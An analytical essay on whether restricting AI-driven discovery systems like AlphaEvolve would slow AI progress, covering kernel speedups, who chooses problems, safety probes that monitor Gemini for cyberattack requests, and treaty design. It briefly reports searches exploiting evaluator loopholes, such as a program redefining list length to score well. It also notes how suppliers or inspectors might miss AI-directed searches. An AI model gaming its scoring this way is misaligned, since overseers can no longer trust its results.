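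More capable models are therefore much better at this kind of search. The speedup on the same task rose from about 1.6 doublings to 5.7 in eleven months. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison in the AlphaEvolve white paper, because it covers several generations of models and the task is close to real AI development.

The test still doesn't measure r. Code that can become 52 times as fast must have started far from the hardware's limits, and a laboratory's production code leaves much less room for improvement. The test also covers only the step from a better model to faster code, not how much the faster code improves the next model. The 3× and 52× figures don't suggest that AI research sped up by anything like those factors. The Anthropic staff who reported a fourfold gain in output were describing all their work, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

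### Restriction when general agents do the same work

Anthropic's test and Amazon's kernel agents show that general models now do much of the work that seemed to need a specialized discovery system. This weakens the case for restricting narrow systems to slow AI development.

If a restriction stops a narrow system from finding a 1% saving and a general agent finds it a month later, the developer loses 1% of a month's training, or about seven hours. The restriction would matter more if the general agent never found the saving. That is more likely for unusual mathematics than for kernels, where any capable agent can use running time as a clear score. Unusual mathematics is also where reviewers would have the most trouble recognizing a use in AI.

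General agents can also choose what to try next, a part of the wider research loop that a restricted mathematical system can't do. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and asked Claude models to choose the next step instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The sample contains only moments when people chose badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall.

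A system that doesn't use general models and can't move to new problems won't find much more after AI improves, so its own feedback loop is weak. However, its results can still feed into the wider loop of AI research, where a 1% saving has the same effect whether it came from AlphaTensor, Claude or an engineer. That saving is equivalent to 3.3 days of algorithmic progress, which grow to about eight with r at 0.59 for AI research as a whole. If r is above 1, the effect keeps growing and doesn't stay small, but the effects of everyone else's improvements grow too, so the narrow system's share of progress remains small.

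The best remaining reason to restrict narrow systems is that they may supply what general agents lack. If agents can propose experiments faster than a laboratory can run them, chips become the bottleneck, and a system that reduces the compute each experiment needs becomes more useful. This reason applies mainly to systems that work on kernels and scheduling. Restricting those systems would hardly slow a laboratory whose general agents can do the same work, unless the laboratory restricted those agents too.

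## Who chooses the problems

The same model can write a Gemini kernel or search for sphere packings, so the simplest way to restrict a general agent is to restrict what people ask of it. The problem-chooser view also favors restricting requests, because people set the problems and decide how to use the answers. This safeguard works only if the people involved can stop a contribution to AI and have some reason to do so.

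### From a question to a production kernel

The rule that AlphaEvolve found for cutting Gemini's matrices into tiles is one of the best-documented cases of a discovery system speeding up AI training. Someone could have stopped it at any of six steps:

| Step | What happened with the Gemini kernel | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Engineers asked for better tile sizes | The engineers and their managers |
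| Evaluator | They timed candidates on real TPUs, using matrix shapes from the kernel's users | Whoever controlled the chips and the data |
| Search | AlphaEvolve proposed rules, using Gemini models | The team that runs AlphaEvolve |
| Verification | Google timed the best rule on matrix shapes kept out of the search | The testers, if the rule had failed |
| Deployment | Engineers put the rule into production | The owners of the training software |
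| Publication | Google reported the speedup but didn't release the kernel | Google, which kept the gain to itself |

Everyone in the last column worked for Google, which wanted a faster kernel, so the six steps amounted to one decision. They would be separate safeguards only if people with different interests controlled them.

When a problem comes from pure mathematics, a mathematician outside Google sets it and checks the answer, Google supplies the search, a journal publishes the result, and an engineer somewhere else may eventually use it. But the people who make the early decisions know the least about that use. Chen and Chow, for example, couldn't have known in 2014 that Muon would use their polynomial method.

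Google's refusal to run a search might not achieve much, because AlphaEvolve isn't the only way to do one. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared harnesses, the programs that run a language model through repeated rounds of proposals and scores. No harness was reliably better than the others across the models and problems tested, and variants of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler alternatives. A customer Google turned away could probably make considerable progress with a capable language model and a simple loop. A check at this step would therefore have to involve the companies that supply the models.

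Verification shows whether an answer is correct or fast, but not what else someone could do with it. People may not read the answer, as with the 7,000-line kernels that Qu and colleagues describe. Deployment looks like a better time to check, since the purpose is obvious by then.

### How much of the work is setting the problem

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a Google DeepMind study, describes in detail what people contribute to a search. Eleven mathematicians from American and European universities used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 16 per person per week.

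The mathematicians usually needed more than one experiment per problem. One, working on a question about matrices, began with short runs and gradually refined the setup before starting runs that lasted several days.

Much of the refining concerned the score. One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (higher-dimensional versions of flat planes) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily reached a certain number and then got stuck, because an attempt that nearly worked with one fewer hyperplane scored no better than one that failed badly. The participant and the AlphaEvolve team decided to look for a way to give partial credit.

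Suppose the score is the number of hyperplanes plus 10 times the share of edges they miss, and lower is better. Five hyperplanes that miss 2% of the edges score 5.2, and five that miss 30% score 8, so the search can favor the set that is closer to working. But four hyperplanes that miss 9% score 4.9, which beats the 5 scored by five hyperplanes that miss none. The penalty for missed edges has to be larger, and the team suggested setting it high.

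The mathematicians also had to close loopholes. One program scored well by defining a new type of list and changing what its length meant. Participants often found that a seemingly successful run was exploiting a loophole.

This evidence supports the problem-chooser view. AlphaEvolve made progress because experts kept redefining their problems, and nothing in the study suggests that it would have switched to another subject, let alone AI, on its own.

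Setting a problem now takes less work. In the version of AlphaEvolve that the mathematicians used, a person can type a short description, and an AI assistant drafts the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. Another agent checks the draft for known loopholes. One participant said that without this help, "I would have never really gotten anywhere." The person still decides what to work on, but someone who can't write the evaluator may also be unable to tell a reviewer exactly what it measures.

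Kernel problems are often easier to set up than the mathematicians' problems were. Candidates are scored by running time, which differs for nearly all of them, so no one has to invent a way to measure partial progress. The work of setting up problems may therefore slow pure mathematics more than it slows AI engineering.

The study covers only a few people, and Google DeepMind was studying its own system. The participants had no strict limits on computing costs. A customer who pays for every run would probably try fewer ideas.

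### One system, four kinds of chooser

Mathematicians, Google's engineers, AI safety researchers and paying customers have all set problems for AlphaEvolve, and the effects on AI have been very different.

Novikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that AlphaEvolve had helped Terence Tao and other mathematicians solve problems posed by Paul Erdős. The solutions have no obvious use in AI. Tao says such tools let mathematicians quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples.

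Google's engineers chose the Gemini kernel and the TPU circuit, which are both relevant to AI training. A 2026 update on AlphaEvolve lists "neural network building blocks" among the areas where the system is driving progress, but gives no details. Better building blocks could matter more than a faster kernel, because they can improve what a model learns as well as how quickly it trains.

Some of Google DeepMind's safety researchers chose a problem that people worried about AI would probably want solved. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second, equally capable language model might double the computation. A probe needs much less, because it is a small classifier that works on the numbers Gemini has already calculated while processing the request.

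AlphaEvolve started from an existing type of probe and tried about 2,500 designs. On test data, its final design had a weighted error rate of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the starting design. The researchers' own best probes did about as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, had a slightly lower error rate of 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run.

The weights in that error rate reflect the researchers' priorities. They wanted the probe almost never to flag innocent users, so a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Wrongly flagging 0.3% of ordinary requests raises the error rate as much as missing 3% of attacks. (AlphaEvolve's search used somewhat different weights.) Someone who cared more about catching attacks would have chosen other weights and probably gotten a different probe.

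Machine-learning problems aren't always easy to set, and this search took a lot of work to set up. Kramár and colleagues ran a small search, checked measures that AlphaEvolve wasn't optimizing, fixed the problems they found, and then ran a larger search. Some of the early improvement seems to have come from lucky random starting points rather than better designs, so they trained each candidate several times to reduce this noise.

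The findings informed the probes Google now uses to monitor Gemini. The project's purpose was safety, but it also contributed to AI in a small way, because cheap monitoring makes a model cheaper to offer to the public. Its method was close to ordinary AI research, since AlphaEvolve was designing a small neural network.

Since July 2026, any paying Google Cloud customer has been able to choose problems for AlphaEvolve. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes how 16 organizations used it before then. Most worked on problems with little connection to AI development, such as warehouse routes, demand forecasts and the speed of programming software.

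A few problems were much closer to AI training. Klarna sped up the training of a large model. Pebble used AlphaEvolve to improve a formula that predicts how fast GPUs will serve AI models. This cut the formula's error by 56% and should make it easier to choose efficient settings. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried AlphaEvolve on GPU kernels for the Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory wanted to improve scientific software, but kernels for AI pose many of the same problems.

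None of the 16 is a leading developer of language models, so the commercial release seems mostly to have made existing kinds of AI cheaper for more companies. The contributions to the most capable models came from problems that Google chose for itself.

### What a supplier can restrict

Google advertises AlphaEvolve to customers for AI work, although as the supplier it could keep them from using it that way. The announcement by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius begins with examples of hard optimization problems, one of which is improving "a training architecture for a large AI model".

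A supplier can also restrict what customers do with the results. Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* allow customers to use these products only for evaluation and testing, unless Google agrees otherwise. Customers may not use them commercially or in production, or disclose their output to third parties. These conditions affect deployment and publication regardless of the subject of the work. It is unclear whether they ever covered AlphaEvolve, which is no longer a preview product.

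A ban on AI work would be hard for Google to enforce. The customer can run the evaluator on any machine and sends Google the scores. Google still has the problem description and the programs its models write, and it could easily spot a request to speed up an attention kernel. But a description can leave out the purpose, as in Georgiev and colleagues' experiment with triangles. The evaluator revealed the purpose in that experiment, though under the commercial arrangement Google doesn't need to have the evaluator.

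The director of engineering at JetBrains, a customer that makes programming tools, says that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." That is good for quality control, but it also leaves every decision about use to the company that benefits.

### Agents that choose their own targets

The problem-chooser view assumes that a person chooses the problems. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, observe that current discovery systems need a predefined research question or work in a constrained search space. They see this as a limitation, and other developers are also trying to remove it.

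*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system intended to discover which questions are worth asking. It explores a collection of documents or data, generates its own hypotheses and selects which to investigate, but a person still chooses the collection. TurinTech's *Optimization driven by your goals* advertises a similar idea for software. Customers can give its tool, Artemis, a goal or "let Artemis find one for you". In the example shown, a person supplied the goal of speeding up two attention kernels. The company's marketing is not evidence of how well Artemis chooses goals.

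A much better-documented system is DuoArchitect, which Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, built on a more general framework called DuoDiscover. DuoArchitect designs prefetchers, the parts of a processor that load data into fast memory before a program needs it. People set the overall goal, the test programs, the limits on storage and the final scoring. Within those limits, AI agents made many of the decisions that a person makes for AlphaEvolve:

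- An orchestrator agent decided which objectives to pursue and assigned them to worker agents. It could also change the weight given to each of three measures of speed.
- The workers wrote their own quick evaluators, called yardsticks. A full evaluation takes more than a day, while a yardstick takes between about a second and 34 minutes.
- The workers modified the simulator to investigate ideas. One found that protecting the slowest processor core's data could make that core 34% faster, and the agents then built a form of this protection into the design.

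In the main run of about 13 days, the agents tried an estimated 19,800 designs on benchmarks. They submitted 1,521 of those to a larger test, and 22 went on to the full evaluation. The best design made simulated processors 9.2% faster than the baseline, compared with 3.5% for the human design that had won a recent competition.

The agents were only moderately good at writing evaluators. Evaluators based on 16 to 20 test programs picked the faster of two designs 77% of the time, and those based on six or fewer did no better than chance. This did little harm, because the larger test determined which designs survived. Orchestration helped somewhat. With the same amount of simulation, an orchestrated run gained 6.4% on one of the three measures, compared with 5.8% for the best of three agents working alone. All the agents used Claude Opus 5.

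These agents chose their own subgoals, but they could not have decided to work on AI training instead of prefetchers, because the person who set the task chose the subject. That person's instructions specified much less of what the agents did. In one run, the workers used 202 different evaluation setups, and an auditor would have had to read them all to check every evaluator.

Whoever chooses the problem keeps more control when the goal is specific. Someone who approves "design a better prefetcher" has a good idea of what the system will produce, but someone who approves "make our data centers cheaper to run" has probably also approved work on AI kernels without naming them.

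The prefetcher itself would help AI only indirectly. It is for ordinary server processors, and Kon and colleagues tested it only in simulation. They estimate that it could replace enough cache memory to make room for about 20% more cores on one AMD design. Like the Borg rule, the extra cores would mostly add general computing capacity. But AI programs were one of the four groups in the benchmark, so faster AI was a small part of the goal from the start.

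### Rules for the people who choose

Whoever chooses a problem loses control of the result once it is published. The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study have published several papers on their discoveries, which anyone can use. So far, the published results have been less useful to AI developers than the ones Google kept private, such as the Gemini kernel. Nobody is known to use the published 48-multiplication scheme in training. Academic mathematicians have good reason to publish everything, but a company has an incentive to keep its most valuable improvements private.

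A rule could apply when someone chooses a problem, a system or a use. Four cases show how differently the options would work:

| Rule | Gemini kernel | Safety probe | Polynomial method later used for Muon | Server prefetcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems about AI | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it | Probably allows it |
| No general models in discovery systems | Blocks AlphaEvolve, allows a simple autotuner | Blocks AlphaEvolve | Allows it | Blocks DuoArchitect |
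| Outside approval before a result enters a training run | Requires approval | Has no effect | Requires approval when a developer adopts it | Has no effect |

A ban on AI problems would stop useful safety work and would not cover the polynomials. An exemption for safety would help, but someone would have to decide which projects qualify, and a better probe design might also suggest a better language model. Requiring approval before use fits the four cases best, but it works only if outsiders can inspect a developer's production software, because a company that approves its own changes is again making only one decision.

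An international agreement could bring in reviewers who have different interests. If it restricted AI research but permitted narrow systems, its drafters would have to decide how to treat general algorithm research. Exempting that research would allow work like the Muon polynomials. Restricting it could affect compilers, scheduling and much of numerical mathematics, and many countries would be reluctant to accept that.

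The drafters would also have to classify AlphaEvolve, which works on narrow problems but relies on a general model. Even a ban on training new models wouldn't stop it, because it can run on existing ones. Inspectors might not notice such a search either. In the comparison with agents working alone, the simulations took about 72,700 core-hours. A single 64-core server could run them in about seven weeks, not counting the language model's computation.

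If the agreement also capped the number of operations in a training run, the Gemini kernel would matter much less, because it carries out the same operations in less time. A developer at the cap could finish 1% sooner but couldn't train a larger model. Algorithms that get more learning out of each operation would matter more, since they would be one of the few ways left to improve a model. If they kept improving by 3× a year, after two years a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run with nine times as many operations would have at the start. Reviewers can easily recognize kernel work, but they would probably miss improvements like Muon's polynomials, which the cap would make more valuable.
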